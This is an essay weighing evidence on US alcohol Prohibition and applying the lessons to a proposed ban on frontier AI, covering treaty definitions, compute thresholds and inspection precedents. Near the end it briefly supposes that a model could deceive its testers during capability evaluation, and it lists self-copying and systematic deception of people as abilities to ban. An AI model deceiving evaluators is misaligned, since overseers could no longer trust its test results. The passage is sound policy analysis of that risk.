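Law and Marks reached a different answer partly because they measured the bans differently. A state might pass a law in one year and begin enforcing it in another, and many of its counties might already have been dry. If a researcher counts the whole state as going dry on the day the law took effect, the law will seem to do little, because nothing changed for many residents that day. Law and Marks corrected for both problems. They also found the same pattern when they compared cities that had been wet until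 a state or federal ban with rural areas that had already been partly dry. However, their result concerns the earlier bans, and a national ban with no legal supplier nearby could have had different effects.

Prohibition also made some of the remaining alcohol more dangerous. Manufacturers had to add poisons such as methanol to industrial alcohol to keep people from drinking it. Bootleggers stole it and tried to remove the poison, often unsuccessfully. In the mid-1920s, federal officials responded by requiring more poison. By one count, poisoned liquor killed 1,064 people in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. These totals probably include people who died from drinking too much ordinary alcohol, since doctors could not always tell the two causes apart.

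In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2020), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka estimated Prohibition's harm by comparing death rates in American cities that legalised alcohol at different times after 1933. Repeal was associated with an 11.6 per cent drop in deaths from accidents other than car crashes. That category includes accidental poisonings, and they conclude that safer alcohol was probably the reason. They could not count the poisonings separately, but the drop is hard to explain otherwise, since easier access to alcohol should cause more falls and drownings.

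Repeal seems to have harmed infants. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2017), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka used county records from 1933 to 1939 to compare counties that allowed alcohol sales, dry counties next to a wet one, and dry counties with no wet neighbour. Infant deaths rose in the first two groups relative to the third, by about the same amount in both. In VoxEU's *Legalise it*, the economists attribute 4,493 infant deaths a year to repeal, roughly 4 per cent of all American infant deaths at the time. They have some evidence that the cause was heavier drinking by mothers who already had a problem with alcohol.

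Counties chose whether to stay dry, so those that became wet may have differed in other ways that affected infants. Such differences are less likely to be the whole explanation because the rise also occurred in neighbouring dry counties, which had not chosen to change anything. The rise there also suggests that a local ban does little for heavy drinkers who can cross the county line.

Prohibition may have slightly lengthened the lives of people born under it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) finds that people born in counties under state or federal Prohibition lived on average 0.17 years (about two months) longer in old age, and attributes the difference to less drinking during pregnancy.

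### Murder

People associate the 1920s with gangsters, and the published national murder rate rose steeply in the early twentieth century and fell after 1933. Illegal trades tend to be violent. A bootlegger cannot sue a supplier who cheats him or call the police when a rival steals his stock, so he may use force.

Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, compared the national homicide rate from 1900 to 1995 with federal spending on enforcing the bans on alcohol and drugs. The homicide rate was higher when spending was higher, even after he accounted for the age of the population, imprisonment, the economy, the availability of guns and the death penalty. He concluded that prohibition had substantially raised the homicide rate.

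The national figures he used are misleading because they cover a changing set of states. In 1900 the Census Bureau collected death records from only ten states. It added others almost every year until 1933, and the ones that joined shortly before Prohibition had high murder rates. If the first states had 4 murders per 100,000 people and an equally populous group with 10 joined them, the "national" rate would rise from 4 to 7 although no state had become more violent. When the sociologist Douglas Eckberg estimated the missing figures in 1995, most of the apparent crime wave disappeared.

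Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, avoided the problem by following individual states and comparing those that had banned alcohol with those that had not. On average, murder rates did not increase when a state banned alcohol. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Owens found weak evidence that the strictest bans reduced murder. She attributes most of the rise in murders to immigration and the growth of cities.

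LSE's *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014) argues that a fall in drunken killings cancelled out the rise in killings over the illegal alcohol trade. The ages of the victims support this. In modern data, drug policies that increase violence between dealers but reduce violence by intoxicated people raise the murder rate among people in their twenties relative to everyone else. Owens (2014) found a similar change, mainly in northern, urban states with many immigrants, as bans on alcohol spread. The total number of murders could therefore have stayed about the same even as a larger share of the victims were in their twenties.

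Livingston's *Murder and the Black Market* uses figures from 64 large cities between 1911 and 1929, although only 46 had enough arrest data for its main calculation. The state or federal government forced nearly all of these cities to go dry, which makes it less likely that they banned alcohol in response to their own crime problems.

He used arrests for drunkenness to measure the size of the alcohol market and found that a market of a given size came with more murders under a ban. He estimated that a ban would reduce a city's total murders only if it cut arrests by at least 33 per cent. If murders rise in proportion to the size of the market, the illegal trade therefore produced about 50 per cent more murders per arrest than the legal one, since a market two-thirds as large would then produce the same number (⅔ × 1.5 = 1).

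Livingston's threshold shows why people studying the same decade can disagree about whether the ban increased murder. Arrests in the mid-1920s were 36 to 52 per cent below their old level, a large enough drop for murders to fall. But if Prohibition caused a drop of only 20–30 per cent at first and almost none later, as Dills and colleagues estimate, it increased murders. The effect also varied by city, and some of Livingston's cities cut drunkenness enough to reduce murder.

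How a government enforces its rules may also matter. South Carolina gave the state a monopoly on alcohol in 1893, so people could still buy it legally, but it was expensive and supply was limited. Bodenhorn (2016), in *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*, found that murder rates rose by about 30 to 60 per cent in the counties with stricter enforcement. That is a large effect for a policy short of a full ban, though the evidence comes from one state with an unusual system.

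Together, the state and city studies are better evidence than the national series. They make it likely that illegal alcohol caused murders, but not that Prohibition caused a large national increase. Whether or not the murder rate rose, Prohibition also made smuggling profitable and filled the courts with liquor cases.

### South Africa and Bihar

Two recent bans took place where officials already collected much better data. South Africa stopped alcohol sales four times in 2020 and 2021, mainly to keep hospital beds free for covid patients. The first ban coincided with a strict lockdown, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced trauma admissions. The second began with almost no warning on 13 July 2020, after the government had relaxed most of the lockdown, and lasted five weeks. Kai Barron and colleagues, in *Alcohol, Violence, and Injury-Induced Mortality* (2024), estimated that it reduced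 deaths from injuries by at least 14 per cent. Violent crime also dropped sharply.

A night-time curfew started with the second ban and might by itself have reduced deaths from violence and accidents. *Unnatural deaths, alcohol bans and curfews* (2021), by Tom Moultrie and colleagues, tested this by comparing periods with different combinations of rules. These deaths fell significantly whenever sales stopped completely, however long the curfew was, but not when the government only limited sales.

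The South African bans show that a sudden stop can prevent deaths within days. They provide little evidence about a ban that lasts for years, because smugglers had only weeks to organise, although some people had alcohol at home or brewed pineapple beer. The American figures fit this pattern, since drinking fell most at the start and partly recovered once illegal suppliers had time to adapt.

Bihar, an Indian state of more than 100 million people, banned alcohol in April 2016. Unlike the Volstead Act, its law also punishes people for drinking. Bihar borders Nepal and three Indian states where alcohol is legal, so smugglers can bring it in from nearby. *Effects of a large-scale alcohol ban* (Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2024) used national household surveys to compare changes in Bihar with changes in neighbouring states. It estimated that the ban reduced the share of men who drank daily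 or weekly by about seven percentage points, or 2.4 million men, and prevented 2.1 million cases of violence by husbands against their wives.

Men had reason to lie to a government survey about a crime, so the survey may exaggerate the fall in drinking. The figures on violence are more believable because they come from women, who had less reason to deny being hit just to hide their husbands' drinking. Even so, 15.5 per cent of men in Bihar admitted to drinking in the 2019–20 survey, a higher share than in Maharashtra, where alcohol was legal in most places.

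Bihar has had some of the same problems as the United States. In December 2022 illegal liquor killed at least 42 people in and around Saran district, and India's National Human Rights Commission put the number at 77. Aaditya Dar and Abhilasha Sahay found in *Designing Policy in Weak States* (2018) that recorded crime rose after the ban. They suggest that enforcing it took police away from other work.

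A ban next to a legal market can therefore still reduce drinking. Bihar's ban reduced it more than the bans in the dry American counties of the 1930s, where infant deaths rose as much as in neighboring wet counties. Bihar's size may have helped, since many of its people live far from a border, and the threat of arrest may have helped too. Neither case suggests that such a ban can stop determined drinkers from finding alcohol.

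### How Prohibition did on the four tests

Almost all brewers, distillers and saloon keepers closed or changed their business under Prohibition. Drinkers complied much less, and by the later 1920s they were probably consuming more than half as much alcohol as before.

Prohibition is hard to judge by how long it delayed alcohol, because people had already been making it for thousands of years. The closest equivalent is how long drinking took to return to its old level. By Blocker's figures, that happened about four decades after repeal, but the Depression and later changes in habits account for an unknown part of the delay.

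Net harm is much harder to judge. If Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20 per cent, it prevented roughly 900 to 2,100 of them a year in a population of about 115 million. It may also have prevented several thousand infant deaths a year, if its effect was the reverse of repeal's. But poisoned liquor may have killed up to a few thousand people in a bad year, and Prohibition could have either raised or lowered the number of murders. These estimates come from different years and methods, so subtracting one from another would be falsely precise. They also leave out the pleasure that millions of moderate drinkers lost and the damage to people who went to prison. Prohibition may well have prevented more deaths than it caused and still have done more harm than good overall.

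The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* calls Prohibition a "miserable failure on all counts", including health. The evidence on cirrhosis and infants makes the verdict on health difficult to defend. The overall verdict is fairer if Prohibition is judged by what its supporters promised. Levine and Reinarman point out in *From Prohibition to Regulation* that prohibitionists were not campaigning to reduce cirrhosis. They expected a sober country to have no more slums and almost no need for prisons, and nothing like that happened. Blocker judges Prohibition as a public health measure and calls it partly successful, a view he repeated nearly 20 years later in a note to Skeptic's reprint of *Did Prohibition Really Work?*.

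Prohibition's clearest failure was that it did not last. The national ban lasted less than 14 years, although its supporters had put it in the Constitution and no amendment had ever been repealed before. Several states kept their own bans after national Prohibition ended in 1933, and the last of them repealed its ban in 1966.

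## Why the alcohol ban did not last

Prohibition cut drinking, but it also created a large illegal trade. Economists can explain much of that trade with a simple model that applies to any ban on something people want to buy. The repeal in 1933 owed more to American politics and the Depression.

### What enforcement does to prices and spending

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, model a ban that punishes sellers. They wrote about drugs, but the reasoning applies equally to alcohol. An illegal seller has to pay for making the product, for hiding it from the police, and for the risk of losing it and going to prison. If many sellers compete, the price settles at the level that just covers these costs:

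price = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Here c is the cost of supplying a unit legally, A is what the seller spends per unit on avoiding the police, p is the probability that the police catch him with it, and F is the punishment expressed in money. We divide by 1 − p because the seller earns nothing on whatever the police seize.

Suppose a bottle of whisky costs $1 to supply legally. A bootlegger spends another 50 cents on hiding it, the police seize one bottle in five, and the punishment is as bad for him as a fine of $4.50 for each bottle they seize. The price is then (1 + 0.50 + 0.2 × 4.50) / 0.8 = $3, three times the legal price.

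How much less people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant, tripling the price multiplies the quantity by 3 raised to the power of the elasticity. Total spending is multiplied by three times that factor.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought, compared with before | Total spending, compared with before |
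| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 58% | 173% |
| −1 | 33% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 19% | 58% |

Economists call demand inelastic when its elasticity lies between 0 and −1. Tougher enforcement then reduces consumption but increases the total amount spent on the illegal product. Competition keeps the average seller's profit at zero, but sellers who escape the police make large profits. In the example, a bootlegger who never gets caught spends $1.50 on a bottle and sells it for $3, and harsher punishment would raise the price and widen his margin. Becker and colleagues argue that these profits pay for bribes and give sellers a reason to kill police officers and competitors.

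Becker and colleagues think a tax usually works better than a ban. If the police can force the price of illegal whisky up to $3 a bottle, the government could legalise whisky and tax it at just under $2 a bottle. Legal sellers would undercut the bootleggers, drinkers would pay almost the same price as under the ban, and the Treasury would collect the tax. This assumes that the police would be as hard on tax evaders as they had been on bootleggers, and that people would not want more whisky just because it was legal. Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on the second point is unclear.

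Miron notes in a separate paper on Prohibition and drinking that there are no data on alcohol prices and quantities for the 1920s, so nobody knows how elastic demand was. He suggests inelastic demand as one possible explanation for Prohibition's modest effect, although many earlier studies find that drinkers respond strongly to prices.

A rough calculation also suggests that demand was inelastic. The Cato Institute cites price data from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition, showing that spirits rose by 270 per cent, to 3.7 times their old price. If people were drinking 30 to 40 per cent less alcohol later in the decade, the elasticity was about −0.3 to −0.4, and spending more than doubled. This is only a guide, because it treats the price of spirits as the price of all alcohol and ignores other changes, such as in incomes.

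The average also hides a difference between rich and poor. *The stock market crash*, a contemporary book that defended Prohibition, argued that the poor had been the saloons' main customers and could not afford whisky at $2.50 a pint, so the rich did most of the illegal spending. President Herbert Hoover appointed the Wickersham Commission to study law enforcement. In *Enforcement*, a chapter of its 1931 report on Prohibition, the commission found that people with money could buy good whisky almost everywhere, and that everyone else could still get plenty of cheap, bad and sometimes poisonous liquor.

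### From beer to spirits

A ban can also shift drinking from beer to spirits, because the cost of hiding alcohol depends mainly on the volume of liquid. If beer is 4 per cent alcohol and whisky 50 per cent, a smuggler has to move 12.5 gallons of beer to deliver the alcohol in one gallon of whisky. If hiding a gallon of either costs $1, the ban adds $12.50 to the cost of supplying that alcohol as beer but only $1 as whisky. Richard Cowan, writing about drugs in the 1980s, used the name "Iron Law of Prohibition" for the idea that tougher enforcement leads to stronger products.

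Fisher's prices fit the theory, since the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent, far more than that of spirits. Before Prohibition, Americans spent about the same on each. By 1929 they drank only a third as much beer per person as in 1909 but more spirits, according to estimates by the economist Clark Warburton that the Cato Institute cites.

The iron law of prohibition is not as strict as its name suggests, though. By Warburton's figures, beer consumption per person rose by 463 per cent between 1921 and 1929, and spirits consumption by 520 per cent. Over the decade, the annual budget of the federal Bureau of Prohibition roughly tripled, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million. If tougher enforcement had steadily pushed people towards spirits, beer should have fallen much further behind. Most of the switch to spirits seems to have happened when the ban began. Another economist, Tun Yuan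 Hu, doubted that Prohibition had increased the drinking of spirits at all, while Warburton thought his own estimate for spirits might be too low.

Beer also survived because some brewers found a way round the problem of its bulk. Companies could legally sell wort, the boiled mash from which brewers make beer, because it contains no alcohol until someone adds yeast. A brewer could buy wort openly and ferment it in a cellar close to his customers. Compact products are easier to hide on a long journey, but that advantage matters much less when sellers can make the product on the spot. By 1931 illegal beer was earning gangs enormous sums in some cities, according to *Enforcement*.

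### The agents and the courts

The federal government employed very few people to enforce Prohibition. *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, another part of the Wickersham report, counts 1,512 enforcement staff in the prohibition service in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, when the country had about 123 million people. If all 2,836 had guarded the nearly 19,000 miles of coast and border, each would have had almost seven miles to watch. The Coast Guard and the customs service also pursued smugglers, but they had other duties and little respect for the prohibition agents.

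Many of those agents were bad at their jobs. In 1920 most earned $2,000 a year or less, and even key staff had no special training until 1927. That year the service's employees had to sit a civil service examination, and 59 per cent of those who took it failed. Turnover among enforcement staff averaged about 40 per cent a year. By mid-1930 the service had caught and dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, extortion, theft and other misconduct, about one for every 11 it had appointed.

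Better agents would have helped, but sellers could quickly replace whatever they lost. Smuggling organisations made a profit if they landed one boatload in five. When the federal services at Detroit began to work together, smugglers moved to other points on the river border with Canada. Officials seized 2,375 stills in 1913, and federal and state officials seized more than 12 times as many in 1929, apparently without reducing the number in operation. Large illegal distillers treated seizures as a business cost, paid their workers' fines and supported the families of those who went to prison.

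The illegal trade also gave legal businesses a reason to want weak enforcement. Production of corn sugar, a main ingredient of illegal whisky, grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929. Corn sugar had some lawful uses, so Congress could not easily ban it. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) noted that such materials gave many influential and otherwise law-abiding people a financial interest in the ban's failure.

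Industrial alcohol was easier to control. By 1930 fewer than 30 companies, with about 50 plants, held permits to make it, and the government set a production quota for each plant. Bootleggers were diverting much less of it than in 1926, partly because illegal distilling had improved so much that they no longer needed it, but *Enforcement* also credits better regulation. Even so, production was too fast for the tests that the rules required, and measuring the output took more chemistry than the inspectors knew. In practice the government relied on the honesty of the large producers.

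The courts were also overwhelmed. In the year to June 1930, more than eight-ninths of federal liquor convictions came from guilty pleas, many of them in exchange for light penalties. About 41 per cent of convictions across the federal courts led to imprisonment, but in three crowded urban districts the figure was between 4 and 6 per cent. In Becker's model, F was small for many city bootleggers, so the risk of punishment did little to raise their prices.

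### How much the states were to blame

The Eighteenth Amendment gave the states and the federal government the same power to enforce the ban. Many states left the work to Washington. New York repealed its own prohibition law in 1923, and Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts had repealed theirs by 1930. Other states kept their laws but barely applied them. In St. Louis in 1926, more than 480 people were convicted of liquor offences, but the courts carried out only 30 sentences and imprisoned four people.

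This federal arrangement was peculiar to the United States, but it does not explain the whole failure, because the ban also struggled in states that tried hard to enforce it. Virginia had a strict law and its own enforcement agency, which cooperated closely with federal officials, yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Kansas had banned alcohol for half a century, and most of its people wanted strict enforcement. A federal survey in 1930 found conditions "fairly normal" in most of the state's counties but bad in its mining regions and its second-largest city. Deaths from alcohol in Kansas had returned to their 1917 level. A more united government would probably have enforced the ban better, but it would have faced the same demand for alcohol in the cities.

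### The campaign for repeal

The alliance behind the ban began to break up once the ban passed. Some members believed in total abstinence, while others had no objection to moderate drinking and mainly wanted to get rid of saloons. The Wickersham Commission thought that many of the moderates turned against the law after the saloons closed, because it forbade a habit they considered harmless and because agents searched homes and sometimes shot people to enforce it. Workers also resented the law, since the authorities could shut a bar more easily than they could stop rich people from drinking in private clubs.

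The commission also blamed the timing. Congress proposed the amendment during the First World War, when people readily accept more government power. Enforcement began soon after the war, when people were reacting against that power. Supporters then let their educational campaigns lapse, assuming that the law would be enough. That was probably a mistake on Becker's model, in which persuasion can reduce demand even when buyers hardly respond to prices.

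Even so, repeal looked unlikely, because it needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The commission's published conclusions also opposed repeal. The White House released them in January 1931, a day early, according to a note to Hoover (1931).

Two organisations led the campaign against the amendment. Rich businessmen, including members of the du Pont family, backed the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. The economist Donald Boudreaux says the du Ponts hoped that taxes on legal liquor would let Congress reduce their income tax, but that mostly people with lower incomes benefited after repeal. Pauline Sabin, who had once supported Prohibition, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929. By 1931 it had three times as many members as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had at its peak, according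 to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*. Prohibitionists had claimed to speak for women and families, so a large women's movement for repeal was especially damaging to them.

### The Depression and lost taxes

*The Price of Prohibition* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1994) argues that the need for tax revenue, not changing moral views, brought about repeal. Before 1913 the federal government depended mainly on customs duties and liquor taxes, so it could hardly afford to ban alcohol. The modern income tax removed this obstacle. By 1920 it supplied 70.3 per cent of federal revenue, according to *One Good Outcome of the Great Depression* (Boudreaux, 2023).

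Income tax revenue then fell sharply during the Depression. Boudreaux puts the fall between 1930 and 1933 at nearly 70 per cent, while Reason's *The Politics of Prohibition* puts it at 60 per cent. Either fall would have made a tax on legal drink very attractive. Congress legalised weak beer in March 1933, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition that December.

The revenue argument explains the timing well, and also why the government could afford the ban at first. But the Depression also made people want the jobs that breweries would bring, and it led them to vote out the party that had defended Prohibition. These changes all came within about three years, so the timing cannot show that revenue was decisive. Boudreaux and Pritchard also seem too quick to dismiss changes in opinion. New York, Montana and Wisconsin had repealed their own Prohibition laws before the slump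 reduced tax revenue. Opposition had been growing for years, and the Depression probably turned it into a majority large enough to change the Constitution. Without the slump, the country might have kept a badly enforced ban for much longer.

### Which causes need millions of drinkers

The table separates the causes that depend on mass demand or cheap production from those that arose from American conditions in the 1920s.

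| Cause | Does it need millions of buyers? | Does it need cheap, small-scale production? | Was it peculiar to the United States in the 1920s? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers quickly replaced stills and bars | Yes, to keep so many in business | Yes | No |
| Cases overwhelmed the courts | Yes, or at least very many offenders | It makes the problem worse | Partly, since federal courts had rarely done such work |
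| Trade shifted to spirits | No, only concealment costs that rise with bulk | No | No |
| Sellers bribed officials | No, only large profits | No | Partly, since politicians influenced who became an agent |
| Smugglers brought in foreign alcohol | No, only buyers who can pay | No | Partly, because of the long border with Canada |
| States stopped cooperating | Mostly, since politicians were responding to voters | No | Yes, in its federal form |
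| The government wanted the tax revenue | Usually, because the tax was on a popular product | No | Yes, in its timing |

A ban on training frontier AI models would avoid the causes at the top of the table. Nobody could train such a model in a cellar, and a company that lost its data centre could not replace it within a week. The courts would have few offenders to try. Most people would also lose little at first if existing chatbots stayed legal, whereas Prohibition took away something that millions already enjoyed. Frontier AI is more like industrial alcohol, with its 50 plants, than like whisky, because few companies could produce it. Regulators could restrict the number of producers and watch each one, although they would need to understand the technology better than the inspectors at those plants did.

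But many of the other causes require only a few very rich customers. A single company or government could want a more capable model badly enough to pay for the secrecy, bribes and foreign facilities needed to violate the ban. A government would not need to bribe the police, since it controls them. Countries outside the ban could supply what it prohibited, as Canada did for American drinkers, and chip makers might come to want weak enforcement, as corn sugar sellers did. The move to compact products would probably have a parallel too, because inspections aimed at very large data centres would give developers a reason to find methods that need less computing power and are easier to hide.

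Becker's model is a poor guide to such a customer because it deals with many small purchases. Raising the price of whisky works by putting off the drinkers who want it least, but the backers of a single project must decide whether the whole attempt is worth the risk. Suppose a forbidden model would cost $10 billion to build and be worth $100 billion to whoever built it. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project after its backers had spent the money, an attempt would still make an average profit of $40 billion. Because only half of such attempts would be caught, the penalty for those caught would have to exceed $80 billion to deter them. With no penalty, inspectors would have to stop more than nine projects in ten.

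These figures are invented, but they show why having few producers is not enough to make a ban work. Prohibition agents faced thousands of sellers, most of whom could be punished if caught. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban might have only a handful of suspects, but some of them might be governments that no court could punish. The inspectors would therefore have to rely much more on finding and stopping projects before they were finished.

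## Whether a ban on advanced AI could be defined and verified

Inspectors can stop a forbidden AI project in time only if they know what the ban covers and can detect violations. Governments managed both fairly well for poison gas. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to define because nobody has built it yet, and harder to verify because the chips that might produce it also run ordinary chatbots.

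The fullest attempt to deal with these problems is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the treaty's articles and a precedent for each. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist yet, so for now the draft is mainly useful as a test of whether such a treaty could work in principle.

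### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who are not talking to each other can still settle on a limit by choosing one that each side can expect the other to think of. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In the Second World War, a rule allowing gas only against soldiers, say, or only in defence might have suited both sides better than no gas at all, but neither could have guessed which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended all restraint.

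This helps explain why the limit on gas was zero. It doesn't explain why armies kept to it, since "no bombing of cities" was just as simple a rule and collapsed early in the war. It does suggest that exceptions are risky. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it in war, and this "some gas" rule is the one Russian troops appear to have broken most often in Ukraine.

"No superintelligence" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but violations would be much harder to recognise. Experts might argue for months about whether a new model was superintelligent, and a company that had got nine-tenths of the way there would not have broken the ban. "No new AI chips" would be closer to Schelling's idea, since a factory either makes them or does not. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a moratorium like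 this and think rival states could easily check compliance themselves. But it would also cut off the supply of new chips for harmless uses, and it would leave existing chips running.

Diplomats writing a treaty can talk to each other, so they can agree on a limit that nobody would have guessed, such as a specific number. But little distinguishes one number from the next, so a government that wants a looser limit can always propose a slightly higher one.

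### A number, a purpose or an outcome

The Volstead Act defined a drink as intoxicating if it contained at least 0.5 per cent alcohol by volume, whether or not anyone could get drunk on it. A chemist could test any brewer's beer against the same limit. But Congress could change the limit without amending the Constitution, as it did in 1933 when it legalised beer of 3.2 per cent alcohol by weight.

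The same Act banned cider and fruit juice made at home only if they could in fact make someone drunk. This outcome test was closer to what people were worried about than the Act's numerical limit, but it was harder to enforce.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. This definition covers chlorine, which is too useful to ban outright, and poisons that nobody has invented yet. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was therefore already illegal before members added that family to the convention's lists in 2019. Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, but quantity is a reasonable guide to it, since a few grams of sarin in a laboratory may have an innocent explanation that a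 warehouse full of it would not.

A ban on superintelligence has to apply whatever the developer wants it for, so it can't follow Scharre and Lamberth's advice to define early bans by purpose. That advice works for weapons, where the user's aim is the problem. But a company that built a superintelligence would probably want to cure diseases and make money, both of which are lawful, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could control the result, those good intentions would make no difference.

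The remaining option is to define the ban by outcome. The draft treaty does this by defining superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Katalina Hernández objects to this kind of definition in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.) She argues that if a law forbids whatever might cause extinction, nobody can be sure a company has broken it until the extinction happens, when no court would be left to enforce it.

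*What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a forum post from 2024, asked whether loose definitions are a problem, since courts apply them all the time. Hernández answers that society can survive a court that mistakes manslaughter for murder. Serious crimes also carry prison sentences, so most people stay well clear of anything that might count as one. She expects an AI ban to carry fines instead, as the European Union's AI Act does. That Act forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those that manipulate people into harming themselves, but it doesn't forbid building them. Multinational companies already arrange their taxes to come as close as possible to evasion without committing it, and she thinks their lawyers would treat an AI ban the same way.

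She would rather ban the abilities a system would need to cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically. Her model is nuclear arms control, which works with exact quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. That is roughly the amount inspectors assume a state would need for a first bomb, and they aim to notice if that much goes missing, but it is not a legal limit.

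Abilities are a better target for a ban than extinction, but they present a smaller version of the same problem, because developers have to train a model before they can test what it can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but say that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Testing might also fail if a model was good at deceiving people, since it might deceive its testers.

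### Compute thresholds

The draft treaty therefore sets a compute threshold, a limit on how much calculation can go into training a model. Engineers count this calculation in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a regulator can refuse permission before any dangerous system exists.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
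| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over the code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ when retraining an existing model | Prohibited |

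The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the finished system could do. This answers most of the legal objection, because the violation occurs before any harm.

The proposed limits on training compute are arbitrary. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they chose a limit below what the best models already used. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when they wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would have exceeded the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above it. The proposal would let people keep using these models but not train new ones above the limit. Hernández regards compute limits as a crude proxy that companies would learn to game.

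A compute threshold also goes out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less calculation, by a factor of three each year according to a 2024 estimate. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft treaty requires no approval at that level. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary calculation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

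Officials could keep lowering the thresholds. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower them immediately in an emergency, although the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. But each reduction would put more people and computers under the rules, and if the reductions continued, the rules would eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. So, like Yudkowsky and Soares, they also want to restrict research on algorithms.

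### Chemical inspections and the Soviet biological programme

Governments have tried to ban whole classes of weapons, sometimes with inspections and sometimes without. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its broad definition of chemical weapons with three lists of chemicals. The first contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a member country may keep at most one tonne of them in total. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors visit some of these plants and check that the equipment and records match the declaration.

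A member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on the other's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has used this power. One likely reason is that a government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand for an inspection in return.

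The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required no declarations and had no inspectors. A member with a complaint could take it to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up soon afterwards, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

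Outsiders had one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The programme was already known by then, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had described it after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin had admitted to it in 1992.

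Inspectors might not have stopped all this. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows it for a vaccine, and a government can clean up before a visit. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of the country's own defences against germ weapons.

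### What inspections give away

The American objection is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals so seldom agree to save money by building fewer weapons. They argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is complying, but that the same inspection may reveal how to attack the inspected state. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can show compliance without revealing too much, and for many weapons no such level exists.

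One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had to convince the United Nations that he had given up his banned weapons. But inspectors who could go anywhere would also learn how he protected himself, and the United States wanted him out of power. He obstructed the inspectors, which looked like proof that he was hiding weapons, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for it in 1998. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great-power rivalries before the Second World War and the superpower rivalry of the Cold War.

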